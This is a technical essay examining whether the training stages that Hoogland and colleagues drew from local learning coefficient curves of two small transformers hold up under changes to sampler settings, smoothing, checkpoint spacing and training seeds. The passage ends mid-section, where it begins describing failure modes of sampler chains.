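# How robust are training stages drawn from learning-coefficient curves?

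## What is estimated and how a curve becomes a list of stages

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights that turn its inputs into outputs, to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its data. Most people follow training by watching the loss, but it can fall smoothly even while the network picks up one ability after another, so several researchers have proposed plotting a second curve beside it. They save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at many training steps and estimate how freely the parameters can move from each one without raising the loss. They place the boundaries between stages where the resulting curve goes flat.

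Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this method to two small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and reported five stages in each. The method is based on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter values give the same behavior. A random sampler estimates the learning coefficient at each checkpoint, and a rule turns the estimates into stage boundaries. Researchers choose the settings of both by hand, so a boundary could come from a change in the network or from the settings.

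### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Around a low point of the loss in parameter space, the loss rises steeply in some directions and slowly in others. In some directions it does not change at all, because the network does not use a parameter or because a change in one weight cancels a change in another. A low point with many flat or nearly flat directions is degenerate, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate it is.

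The definition that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, gave works by counting volume. Take a local minimum w∗ of the loss ℓ and a small ball around it. Pick a tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds ℓ(w∗) by less than δ. As δ shrinks toward zero, so does the volume, and it follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1)

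where c is a constant, m is a positive whole number (the multiplicity) and λ is the LLC. If m is 1, this is a plain power law: halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Put in terms of information, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the parameters when the permitted error halves.

Losses with a single parameter show how the exponent behaves. If the loss is w², it is below δ when |w| is less than δ^(1/2). That interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval's length stays the same as δ shrinks, and the LLC is 0. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the exponents add. Hoogland and colleagues give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, which has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A minimum where all d parameters are quadratic has an LLC of d/2, and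 more degenerate minima have lower LLCs. The LLC is therefore a bit like half a count of the parameters in use, with weakly used parameters counting for less.

The steepness of the loss does not affect the exponent. At every tolerance, a loss of 100w² gives an interval ten times narrower than w² does, so the exponent is 1/2 for both. Lau and colleagues also proved that the LLC keeps its value under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Both properties hold in the limit of vanishing tolerance, but no practical sampler works in that limit.

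### The estimator

Nobody can measure V(δ) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues draw random parameters near w∗ instead, with a preference for low loss, and look at how much higher the loss is on average than at w∗ itself:

λ̂(w∗) = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w∗))

Here n is the number of data points and β is the inverse temperature; the two only ever matter as the product nβ. The average E runs over the localized distribution

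p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w∗‖²)

whose first term favors low loss and whose second term, with localization strength γ, penalizes distance from the checkpoint.

An average loss can be used to estimate a volume exponent, as the case with m = 1 and no distance penalty shows. If the volume with excess loss below δ grows as δ^λ, then the density of volume at excess loss δ is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The distribution weights this density by exp(−nβδ), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

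When the penalty is restored, Lau and colleagues show that their average matches the leading terms of the penalized distribution's free energy. They only conjecture that the coefficient in those terms equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

A single quadratic direction shows what depends on γ. Let the loss there be (h/2)u², with h the curvature and u the distance from the checkpoint. The localized distribution is then a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction contributes

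½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. In a steep direction nβh is much larger than γ and the contribution is close to the correct 1/2. In a shallow one γ dominates and the contribution is close to 0, although the LLC still counts a full half. The ratio γ/nβ therefore acts as a soft cutoff on curvature.

For example, with nβ = 20 and γ = 100, a direction of curvature 50 contributes 0.45 to the estimate and a direction of curvature 0.5 contributes 0.045. Lowering γ to 10 barely changes the first contribution, to 0.495, but raises the second more than fivefold, to 0.25. At finite settings, the estimate is therefore closer to a count of the directions curved enough to register than to the LLC itself. Unlike the LLC, it also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling a weight changes its curvature h but not γ.

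### The sampler and its settings

To draw from the localized distribution, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps starting from the checkpoint. The standard update, as Lau and colleagues print it apart from notation, is

Δw = −(ε/2) [nβ ∇ℓ(w) + γ (w − w∗)] + N(0, ε)

The gradient ∇ℓ(w), computed on a small random batch of data, points uphill, so the minus sign moves the parameters downhill. The second term in the bracket pulls them back toward the checkpoint like a spring. The last term adds normal noise of variance ε to every parameter. Without the noise, this would be ordinary gradient descent with an added pull toward the checkpoint. The noise keeps the parameters moving, and over many steps their positions approximate draws from the localized distribution.

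The appendix of Hoogland and colleagues prints this update without the minus sign and with γ/2 where the standard form has γ. Taken literally, those steps would climb the loss and move away from the checkpoint. The missing minus sign must be a misprint, since such a sampler could hardly have produced the stable curves in the paper. The γ/2 also doesn't match the distribution in their main text, because it halves the pull toward the checkpoint. It is harder to tell whether the experiments also used the halved pull, because versions of the paper differ over whether the pull per step is εγ/2 or εγ/4. Anyone who copies a value of γ from the paper may therefore be off by a factor of two.

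Lau and colleagues say the **step size (ε)** is the most important setting in their experience. It sets the length of each gradient step and the variance of the noise. If it is too small, the chain ends before it has spread out, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the updates become numerically unstable, and the estimate is too high or overflows. Even between these extremes, SGLD with a constant step size does not converge to exactly the intended distribution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the estimator as probably biased by an amount that depends on ε, and lists the size of that bias as an open problem.

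**Localization strength (γ).** If γ is too large, the spring overwhelms the gradient and the estimate stops responding to the shape of the loss landscape. A γ that is too small can let the chain move into a region of lower loss than the checkpoint, which can even make the estimate negative. How soon the spring limits the chain's spread also depends on ε. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) writes the update with the loss gradient removed, which describes directions where the loss is flat. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εγ/2 and adds noise. After s steps, the variance in such a direction is about εs, as long as εγs is far below 1. The spring begins to limit the variance when s approaches 1/(εγ), and the variance levels off near 1/γ.

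That condition can fail badly in ordinary use. For the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of up to 3,000 steps, so εγs is at most 0.0006. At those values the spring has almost no effect in flat directions, and the step size and chain length determine how far the parameters move.

The **inverse temperature (nβ)** is the weight of the loss relative to the noise, and it also multiplies the final estimate. In theory, β should be 1/log n, which gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million data points. Hoogland and colleagues found this value hard to use because a large n requires a step size so small that the gradient dominates the noise, and the chains then have to be longer and the batches larger. They instead set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, so a batch of 100 gives 21.7. This choice affects the estimate when there is a cutoff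 at γ/nβ, because a higher nβ includes shallower directions. In the ideal case it would have no effect, because the average excess loss would fall in exact proportion as nβ rose.

**Chains and burn-in.** A chain is one run of the sampler from a checkpoint, and researchers average over several chains to reduce noise. Every chain starts at w∗, where the excess loss is zero, and the loss takes time to climb to its typical level. Including those early steps would lower the average, so researchers discard them, which is called burn-in. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their tests on deep linear networks. They warn that the loss along the chain should be flat before averaging starts, because even a slow upward drift can cause serious underestimation.

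Hoogland and colleagues also restart the random number generator from the same seed at every checkpoint, so all the estimates in a run use the same sequence of noise and, at a fixed batch size, the same batches. This makes the curve smoother, and they found that it did not change the overall shape. But neighboring estimates then share part of their sampling error, so smoothness alone is weak evidence that the error is small.

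Their rule of thumb is to choose a step size large enough for the estimate to converge within a chain but small enough to avoid instability. Subject to that, γ should be as small as possible without letting chains escape to better optima, and β as large as possible, up to 1/log n. This rules out many bad settings but leaves a range of acceptable ones. Several of the method's developers belong to Timaeus, the research group that maintains the standard software, and its *Welcome to devinterp’s documentation!* (2024) called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science". *DevInterp* (2026), released by Snell, Wind and colleagues, still takes the step size, nβ and the number of chains and draws from the user, with a warning that all sampling is sensitive to such choices. Some later work keeps the estimator but changes the sampler. For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses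 a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter.

### Why plateaus were expected to separate stages

The reason for looking at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability distribution to the parameter values and updates it as data arrive. The probability of the region around a minimum w∗ is proportional to exp(−F), where the free energy F is approximately nℓ(w∗) + λ log n. A region can thus have high probability because its loss ℓ is low or because its LLC λ is low. The loss matters more as the number of data points n increases, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and an LLC 10 higher. With little data, A holds most of the probability. B overtakes it once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 data points, and soon afterwards holds nearly all the probability. With a series of such regions, the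 probability moves abruptly from one to the next, and the loss falls and the LLC rises each time. Hoogland and colleagues apply this to training by analogy, replacing n with training time. The network should move from the neighborhood of one critical point to the next, and the LLC curve should level off between moves. They define a stage as the period of change between two plateaus.

How far the analogy holds is uncertain. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) tested it on a very small network. In one configuration, every known transition during training lowered the loss and raised the LLC. Ignoring constant terms, the free energy formula predicts that transitions of this kind have Bayesian counterparts, and the computed free energies supported several specific counterparts. But gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, and the LLC curves of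 real transformers sometimes fall. The formula allows the LLC to fall at constant loss, because that would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of the falling stages an open problem.

A more basic problem is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one. If the ball around w∗ contains points with lower loss, the volume V(δ) no longer shrinks to zero with δ, and the scaling exponent loses its meaning. The sampler still returns a number, but a downhill slope at the checkpoint can bias it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that with enough localization their estimates stay stable throughout training. They speculate that the estimator may be giving the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current parameters are at a critical point. Stable estimates are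 enough to apply the boundary rule, but they don't establish what the curve measures during training.

### From the curve to the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues first fit a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method, to draw a smooth curve through the noisy estimates. They then compute the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step t, reasoning that the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary wherever the slope equals zero.

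Placing a boundary is simple at a peak or a trough, because the slope crosses zero as the curve changes direction. These are turning-point boundaries. The curve can also slow down and then continue in the same direction, and there the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. The rule then needs a tolerance, and it places a boundary where the absolute slope is both below the tolerance and at a local minimum. Requiring a local minimum keeps neighboring points on one slow stretch from all counting as boundaries. These are tolerance boundaries, and whether they exist depends on the tolerance chosen.

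A turning point is also an imperfect fit to the theory. The Bayesian picture suggests a stable period between two transitions, but the rule also places a boundary at the top of a sharp peak, where the slope is zero even though the curve starts falling as soon as it stops rising.

Hoogland and colleagues say the outcome is sensitive to four choices: how far apart the checkpoints are, how heavily the curve is smoothed, whether the slope is taken in t or in log t, and where the tolerance is set. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgment. The choices affect some boundaries more than others. Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a brief dip. Heavy smoothing can turn a shallow dip between two rises into a slowdown, which removes two turning points and leaves at most a tolerance boundary. Light smoothing can leave extra peaks and troughs caused by sampling noise.

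Choosing between t and log t affects only some kinds of boundary. The slope in log t is the slope in t multiplied by t, so for a given smooth curve both are zero at the same steps, and turning-point boundaries stay where they are. Tolerance boundaries can move, because the same rise per step gives a larger slope in log t later in training. A rise of 0.001 per training step is a slope of 1 in log t at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so a late slowdown has to be far flatter per step to pass the same test. Multiplying by t can also shift the point where the slope is smallest.

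The sampler's settings affect the stage boundaries through the estimated curve, and a change in settings can alter the curve's height without moving its plateaus. If a new value of γ added 20 to every estimate, the slope would not change and no boundary would move. If it doubled every estimate, the turning points would stay in place but the slope would double, so a slowdown whose slope was below the tolerance might now exceed it unless the tolerance were doubled too.

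A change in the relative weight of steep and shallow directions is more serious, because it could move the curve's peak to another checkpoint or remove it. Suppose the network gains steep directions and loses shallow ones over some stretch of training. The estimate adds the two effects and peaks where the gains and losses cancel. That point depends on γ and nβ, which determine how much each shallow direction counts.

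Step size can also affect the curve. *From Global to Local* (2025) estimated LLC curves over training for individual attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text. A sampler with adaptive steps gave more consistent curves across a range of step sizes than plain SGLD, which could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. Inaccurate values do not necessarily misplace the stage boundaries, because curves at very different heights can still turn at the same checkpoint. Curves at nearly the same height can also turn at different checkpoints, so a test of the stages has to compare where the plateaus fall.

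## Two small transformers: boundaries, seeds and checkpoint spacing

The stages date from February 2024, when Hoogland, Wang and colleagues posted *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In 2025 Hoogland and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* with "and" in place of "Drives" in the title, a weaker causal claim. The stage boundaries are the same in the first version and the revision.

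### The models and their stages

The language model is a two-layer transformer with 3,355,016 parameters. It has only attention layers, without the feed-forward layers that most transformers also have. Its vocabulary is 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about three quarters of its parameters convert tokens into vectors and back. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The loss is the average cross-entropy of its next-token predictions.

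The regression transformer is far smaller, with 51,717 parameters in two layers that do include feed-forward parts. Each training sequence is a regression problem with four hidden weights and eight examples, each pairing an input with a noisy output. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it. The hidden weights are new in every sequence, so the network cannot memorize them and has to infer them from the context, which is called in-context learning. Training ran for 500,000 steps with mean squared error as the loss.

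| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | tolerance |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | turning point (peak) |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | turning point (trough) |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | tolerance |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | end of training |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | tolerance |
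| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | turning point (peak) |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | tolerance |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | turning point (trough) |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of training |

The stages differ greatly in size. In the regression model, the estimate rises by about 170 up to step 40,000, falls by 56 by step 320,000, and then rises by less than 4. In the language model, it rises by about 58 overall, and its only fall is 1.57, in LM3.

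The first version has the same numbers but describes the sampler less consistently. For the two-layer language model, its text gives a localization strength γ of 100 and its table gives 200, while the revision gives 100 in both places. One value was probably a misprint, because changing γ would be unlikely to leave every entry in the stage table the same.

### Which boundaries need a tolerance

The last column of the table follows from the signs of the LLC changes. The smoothed curve is higher at step 6,500 than at step 900 or step 8,500, so it must peak somewhere between steps 900 and 8,500, whatever the tolerance. The same argument gives the trough between LM3 and LM4, the peak between LR2 and LR3, and the trough between LR4 and LR5.

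Two consecutive rises or two consecutive falls give no such guarantee, so LM1–LM2, LM4–LM5, LR1–LR2 and LR3–LR4 are tolerance boundaries. Neither the first version nor the revision gives a number for the tolerance where it describes the rule.

With the tolerance at zero, only the four turning points would remain, two per network, so each network would have three stages. The language model's curve would rise to step 6,500, dip until 8,500 and rise again to the end. The regression model's would rise to 40,000, fall until 320,000 and then rise slightly.

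In the first version, Hoogland and colleagues instead loosened the tolerance for the regression model. This produced four more candidate boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, and raised the number of stages from five to nine. All four are slowdowns within a longer rise or fall. So the same curve gives three, five or nine stages depending on one threshold. The revision omits the nine-stage list.

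That list also oddly describes the boundary at 126,000 as a plateau and the one at 320,000 as only a near plateau. The signs imply the reverse, because the slope must pass through zero where the curve turns from a long fall to a rise. The exact zero may lie slightly to one side of 320,000, or the two entries may be a mistake.

In the first version, Hoogland and colleagues used a second method, which does not involve the LLC, to support the boundaries. They recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training and used principal component analysis to reduce the record to a path in three dimensions. They then looked for moments when the path turned sharply or circled around a fixed point, which they called forms. The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000.

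The match in the regression model is looser. Its forms are at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900, and the paper gives each one a range of steps over which it shapes the path. The first range, 1,800 to 2,600, misses the LR1–LR2 boundary at 1,000. The second ends at the 40,000 boundary, and the third ends just short of the 126,000 boundary. None of the four ranges contains the extra boundaries that the looser tolerance produced, so the forms only weakly support those boundaries. The first version also warns that the same analysis produces such bends when applied to a pure random walk. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the forms pass stricter tests, but the revision drops the method.

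Hoogland and colleagues suspect that a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens made the plateau at step 900 in the two-layer language model more prominent, because each pair of neighboring tokens then occurs more often in the text. They also trained a one-layer model, in which the LLC estimate drops between steps 400 and 900. Several of the behavioral changes they found at step 900 in the two-layer model also happen at step 900 in the one-layer model, where that step is the second boundary rather than the first.

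They did not examine the drop closely. They had sampled the one-layer model with three times the step size and three times the γ, so the extra boundary could come from the architecture or from the sampler settings.

The boundary at 17,000 is also less of a pause than the word "plateau" suggests, because the curve goes from a steep climb to a nearly flat stretch that lasts to the end of training. On average, the estimate rises by about 12 per unit of log t in LM4 (one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in steps) and by only 1.6 in LM5. A tolerance loose enough to allow a boundary at 17,000 could easily allow others on the flat stretch. Hoogland and colleagues say LM5 could be divided further, but they draw no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training.

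### What a change of scale does

The slope in log t is t times the slope in t, so the four turning points are the same for both. Replacing every estimate λ̂ with g(λ̂), where g is a smooth function whose derivative is always positive, also leaves the turning points in place, because it multiplies the slope by g′(λ̂). Taking the logarithm of every estimate is one example.

This only works if the smooth curve is fitted before the scale is changed. Fitting a new curve to the logarithms of the estimates, or fitting against log t instead of t, smooths some parts of training more heavily than others, which can move a peak or remove a shallow one.

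A change of scale can move a tolerance boundary or remove it altogether. Suppose the slope per step is smallest at step 900 and grows quadratically on either side, reaching twice its minimum 450 steps away:

dλ̂/dt = k [1 + ((t − 900)/450)²]

The candidate boundary is at step 900 when the slope is measured in t. Measuring it in log t multiplies the slope by t, which moves the minimum to step 750. If the slowdown is twice as wide, so that the slope in t takes 900 steps to double, the slope in log t increases throughout. It then has no local minimum, so there is no boundary at any tolerance.

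The slopes also differ greatly in size between models. The estimate rises by an average of 0.029 per training step in LM1 and 0.001 in LM4. If the LM1 curve slowed to a tenth of its average slope at step 900, it would still be rising about three times as fast per step as the LM4 curve does on average. A tolerance in plain steps loose enough to include the boundary at 900 would therefore be too loose to tell a pause in LM4 from ordinary growth. This is a good reason to use log t, but it also means that the four tolerance boundaries depend partly on the choice of scale.

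### How close together the checkpoints must be

Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps, which gave 5,000 checkpoints, and did most of their analysis on every tenth one. LM3 lasts 2,000 steps, so it contains about 20 of the checkpoints they analyzed. It would contain only two, at steps 7,000 and 8,000, if checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and none if they were 5,000 steps apart.

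We can roughly reconstruct a coarser curve from the stage table if we assume that the estimate changes linearly in log t within each stage. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the curve peaks at step 7,000 and bottoms out at step 8,000, and the dip between them is about 0.8, half its real depth. Even light smoothing might remove a dip that rests on two points. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, both turning points disappear and the curve only slows down. It rises by about 3.4 between steps 5,000 and 10,000, a slope of about 5 per unit of log t, compared with slopes of 11 and 12 on either side. Whether even one boundary remains depends on the tolerance.

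Logarithmic spacing does not necessarily help. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the checkpoints nearest LM3 are at steps 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Only one of these falls inside LM3, and the learning-coefficient estimate rises across all three.

LM1 is even easier to miss. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the only checkpoint before step 900 is the untrained network, so the curve could not show a slowdown there.

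For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues saved 190 checkpoints, 100 evenly spaced over training and 90 logarithmically spaced. The evenly spaced ones are about 5,000 steps apart, so at most the starting point falls within LR1, which ends at step 1,000. The logarithmic ones resolve this stage. The step numbers in the paper's figures (507, 1,124, 3,247, 9,375 and so on) fit a series in which each step number is about 14% higher than the last, which would put more than 40 checkpoints before step 1,000. The candidate boundary at 7,500 also depends on the logarithmic checkpoints, because the nearest evenly spaced ones are near 5,000 and 10,000. The later boundaries don't depend on them in this way, since each stage from LR3 onward contains at least 17 evenly spaced checkpoints.

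Hoogland and colleagues do not report applying the rule again to a thinned set of checkpoints. The estimates already exist, so the test would only require dropping four in five of them, or nine in ten, refitting the smooth curve and checking which boundaries reappear. Repeating this with different subsets would also show how far each boundary moves by chance.

Hoogland and colleagues do discuss coarse checkpoints in connection with their other method. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues plotted the path of a transformer's outputs from a few checkpoints and found a sharp corner. With many more checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues found a smooth bend in the same place. They warn that widely spaced checkpoints can create false corners and that features of such a path can disappear when checkpoints are closer together.

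Studies of other models are likely to space checkpoints further apart, mainly because estimating the LLC takes so much compute. Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours on one GPU, and estimating its LLC curve took about 200. A researcher with a larger model may have to use only a few dozen checkpoints, and a dip as brief as LM3 would then be hard to find even with a perfect sampler.

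### Five training runs

The revision repeats each experiment with five training seeds, which the paper says vary the network's starting parameters and the order of the training batches. The first version's language results came from a single run. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five language runs, but LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five stages of the regression model appeared in every run, with what they call "remarkably little variance".

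So the stages are not accidents of one training run. This matters most for LM3, because a dip of 1.57 in a single noisy curve would not be convincing. Five runs are still a small sample. A stage that appears in only 55% of runs would appear in all five about one time in twenty.

Across seeds, the stages recur in number and order more than in exact position. According to the first version, the regression model's stage boundaries shift slightly from run to run, but neither version has a table of end steps for the other seeds. So it is unclear whether the LM2–LM3 boundary stays within a few hundred steps of 6,500 or moves by a thousand or more.

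The regression runs also may not be fully independent. According to an appendix on training, the models share their initialization and the input vectors within each batch, and differ in their tasks and task order. This may refer to a separate set of runs, but if it applies to the five seeds, they had more in common than the main description suggests, and their close agreement is less surprising.

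The split in LM5 is what we would expect if the boundary depends on the tolerance, because the curve is almost flat for 33,000 steps and small wiggles can take its slope below the threshold and back. Hoogland and colleagues also used fewer sampler chains for the additional language runs to save computing time, which probably made those curves noisier. The extra stages could come from real differences between the runs or from that noise.

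Apart from the number of chains, the paper reports no change in the sampler's settings, the smoothing or the tolerance between the repeated runs. If some combination of these choices produced a false peak whenever a network passed through a certain phase of training, the peak would appear in all five runs. Agreement between seeds is good evidence against chance, but it is little evidence that a different γ or tolerance would give the same stages.

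### Small stages and sampler noise

The paper's one figure for the noise between repeated estimates comes from the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimation with different sampler seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The difference between two independent estimates would have a standard deviation of about 5.9, which is 4.2 times the square root of two. The changes in LR2 and LR4 are far larger than this. The rise of 21.4 in LR1 is about 3.6 times as large, and the fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about twice as large. The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is well within the noise and is smaller than even the standard deviation of a single estimate.

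This comparison makes the small stages look less reliable than they are. Every checkpoint in a run has the same sampler seed, so part of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. The smooth curve also draws on many checkpoints, about 40 in LR5, which averages out some of the error that is not shared. The paper does not report how much of the 4.2 is shared, so that figure is not enough to calculate the slope's uncertainty. An average over all of training may also understate the noise in a particular stage.

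The curve rises after step 320,000 for all five training seeds. If noise alone decided the direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. LR5 is therefore probably a real feature of the measured curve, though one run would not be enough to establish it. The rise is small, however, so the LR4–LR5 boundary is more fragile than the label "turning point" suggests. If the true change after step 320,000 were zero, the boundary would be the start of a flat stretch, and its position would depend on the tolerance.

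There is no matching noise figure for the language model, and 4.2 cannot be carried over directly because the network, sampler settings and curve height all differ. If the noise were the same fraction of the total rise before the peak, it would be about 1.2, only slightly less than the estimate's fall of 1.57 in LM3, but this is a rough guess. Two of the language model's four boundaries depend on the LM3 dip, so repeated sampling between steps 6,000 and 9,000 would be more useful than another pass over the whole run.

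The peak at the end of LR2 is the safest of the eight boundaries. The curve rises by 149 before it and falls by a total of 56 after it, so neither noise of a few units nor a different tolerance could remove it. Its position is less certain, because at the average rate of LR3 the curve does not fall 4.2 below the peak until about step 59,000. Errors of that size could therefore move the highest point by thousands of steps if they varied between checkpoints.

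## The regression transformer: changing the sampler's settings

All five training runs of the regression model were measured with much the same sampler, so we can't tell from their agreement what results a different sampler would have given. Hoogland and colleagues examined this in an appendix, which they offer as a worked example for people adapting the estimator to new models. They kept the trained network fixed and changed the sampler in four ways.

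| What they varied | Checkpoints in the plot | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size, from 1,024 to 524,288 sequences | whole curve | little, past some threshold |
| Minibatch size | eight | negligible |
| Same or different random seeds at each checkpoint | whole curve | same shape, noisier with different seeds |
| Step size, inverse temperature and localization strength | one | used to choose the settings |

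The settings in the last row are the most likely to move a stage boundary, but there is the least evidence about them. A boundary depends on the slope of the curve, and from a single checkpoint we can see only how the settings affect the height of the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues say they also tried the chosen settings at some earlier checkpoints, but they don't show those results.

### Dataset size, minibatches and seeds

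The sampler computes its gradients on minibatches from a fixed pool of sequences, which held 2²⁰ (about a million) for the published curve. A small pool could distort the estimate because the network trained on fresh sequences at every step and never fitted the ones in the pool. A chain might find parameters that happen to do better than the checkpoint on 1,024 sequences, which would make the excess loss too low. The estimates settled quickly as the pool grew, so the pool's size doesn't explain the shape of the published curve.

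We can infer little about temperature from this, however. In the theory, a larger dataset gives the loss more weight because n multiplies β, but Hoogland and colleagues fixed that weight separately and changed only the pool they drew minibatches from.

For the minibatch check, they measured the loss both on the minibatch that supplied the gradient and on a freshly drawn one. Using a fresh minibatch would reveal any bias from using the same data to update the sampler and to measure its loss. Neither measurement showed much effect at the sizes they tried.

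In the first version of the paper, both checks used 8 chains of 2,000 steps, while the published curve used 10 chains of 5,000. The published estimates have a standard deviation of 4.2 across sampler seeds. Using eight chains instead of ten would raise that to about 4.7, and the shorter chains would raise it further. So an effect as large as the rise of 3.56 that makes up LR5 can look negligible on these plots.

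The seed check compares two full curves, one where every checkpoint gets the same sequence of random noise and one where each checkpoint gets its own. With training time on a logarithmic axis, the two are hard to tell apart until late in training, where the curve's changes are smallest and separate seeds make it visibly noisier.

A single quadratic direction shows why a shared seed smooths the curve. Once the noise sequence is fixed, the chain's path depends only on the curvature and the settings. Two neighboring checkpoints with nearly the same curvature give nearly the same path, and so nearly the same error. If each estimate has standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the difference between them has standard deviation

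σ √(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 4.2, a correlation of 0.9 between the noise at consecutive checkpoints lowers the standard deviation of the difference in noise from 5.9 to 1.9. The curve looks three times smoother, but each point is as far from the sampler's long-run average as before. If the noise pushes the chains unusually far, a whole stretch of the curve comes out too high.

The correlation also fades as the network changes, so the shared error can drift over training and add a broad, smooth bump. Fitting a Gaussian process won't remove this bump, but a second full curve with a different seed would reveal it.

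Bias, the error that would remain after averaging over every possible seed, is a separate problem. It can arise because the step size is too large or the chain is too short, and using the same seed everywhere does not affect it.

### What the grid varies

For the grid, Hoogland and colleagues rewrote the sampler's update with one coefficient for each of its three terms. In the standard form of SGLD, these are

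b = εnβ/2, g = εγ/2, and ε

where b multiplies the gradient, g multiplies the pull toward the checkpoint, and ε is the variance of the noise. They then ran the sampler for many combinations.

It is unclear which checkpoint the sweep used. The first version labels the plot as step 500,000, the end of training. The revision labels it as step 27,072, well before the peak of the curve, though its text still refers to final checkpoints. The revision may show a new sweep or correct an old label.

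The choice of coefficients makes one direction of the grid less informative than it looks. Suppose ε doubles while b and g stay the same. Because b and g contain ε, this halves both nβ and γ. In a quadratic direction of curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement by

a = 1 − bh − g

and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance settles at ε/(1 − a²). The contribution to the estimate is nβ times h/2 times this variance. Since nβ = 2b/ε, it comes to

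bh / (1 − a²)

and ε has dropped out. In a purely quadratic landscape with exact gradients, the estimate would therefore stay the same all along the ε axis of the grid, even if the steps were far too large for an accurate answer. (This assumes that the final multiplication uses the same nβ as the sampler.) Any change along that axis comes from minibatch noise or from the parts of the landscape that aren't quadratic. That is worth knowing, but it isn't a test of step size with the temperature and localization held fixed.

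The ratio g/b equals γ/nβ, the soft cutoff below which a direction's curvature has little effect on the estimate. Moving along the other two axes changes this cutoff and therefore the relative weight of steep and shallow directions. Testing whether this shifts a stage boundary would require running the same grid at many checkpoints.

### Which settings produced the published curve

The settings behind the published curve are uncertain. The revision's text sets nβ to m/log m, where m is the minibatch size. For the regression model, m is 1,024, so nβ would be about 148, but the table of settings lists 66.7.

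The table's value of 66.7 is probably right. The first version lists b = 0.01 and ε = 0.0003 for this model, and 2 × 0.01/0.0003 is 66.7. The rule in the text doesn't give 66.7 for any minibatch size that is a power of two, since 256 gives 46 and 512 gives 82. The rule does fit the language model, whose nβ of 21.7 matches a minibatch of 100.

If the sampler ran at 66.7 and the final multiplication used the same value, only the description is wrong. If the multiplication used 148 instead, every estimate for the regression model is 2.2 times as large as it should be. That would not move the turning points but could change the tolerance boundaries.

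The revision is also inconsistent about the localization strength. Its table gives γ = 13.3, which converts to a pull of 0.001 per step by its own formula, but the caption of its dataset-size plot gives 0.01. The first version gives 0.01 for both the dataset-size check and the main curve. The check may have used a pull ten times stronger than the main curve did, or someone may have misplaced a decimal point when converting the values for the table.

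In the standard form, a pull of 0.001 corresponds to γ = 6.7 and a cutoff γ/nβ of 0.1, while a pull of 0.01 corresponds to γ = 67 and a cutoff of 1. Anyone trying to reproduce the curve would have to try both pulls.

### Three ways a chain can fail

Hoogland and colleagues describe three failures that they met while tuning the sampler, and they recommend a plot for spotting them. The plot shows the running estimate after each step of the chain. After τ steps, this is

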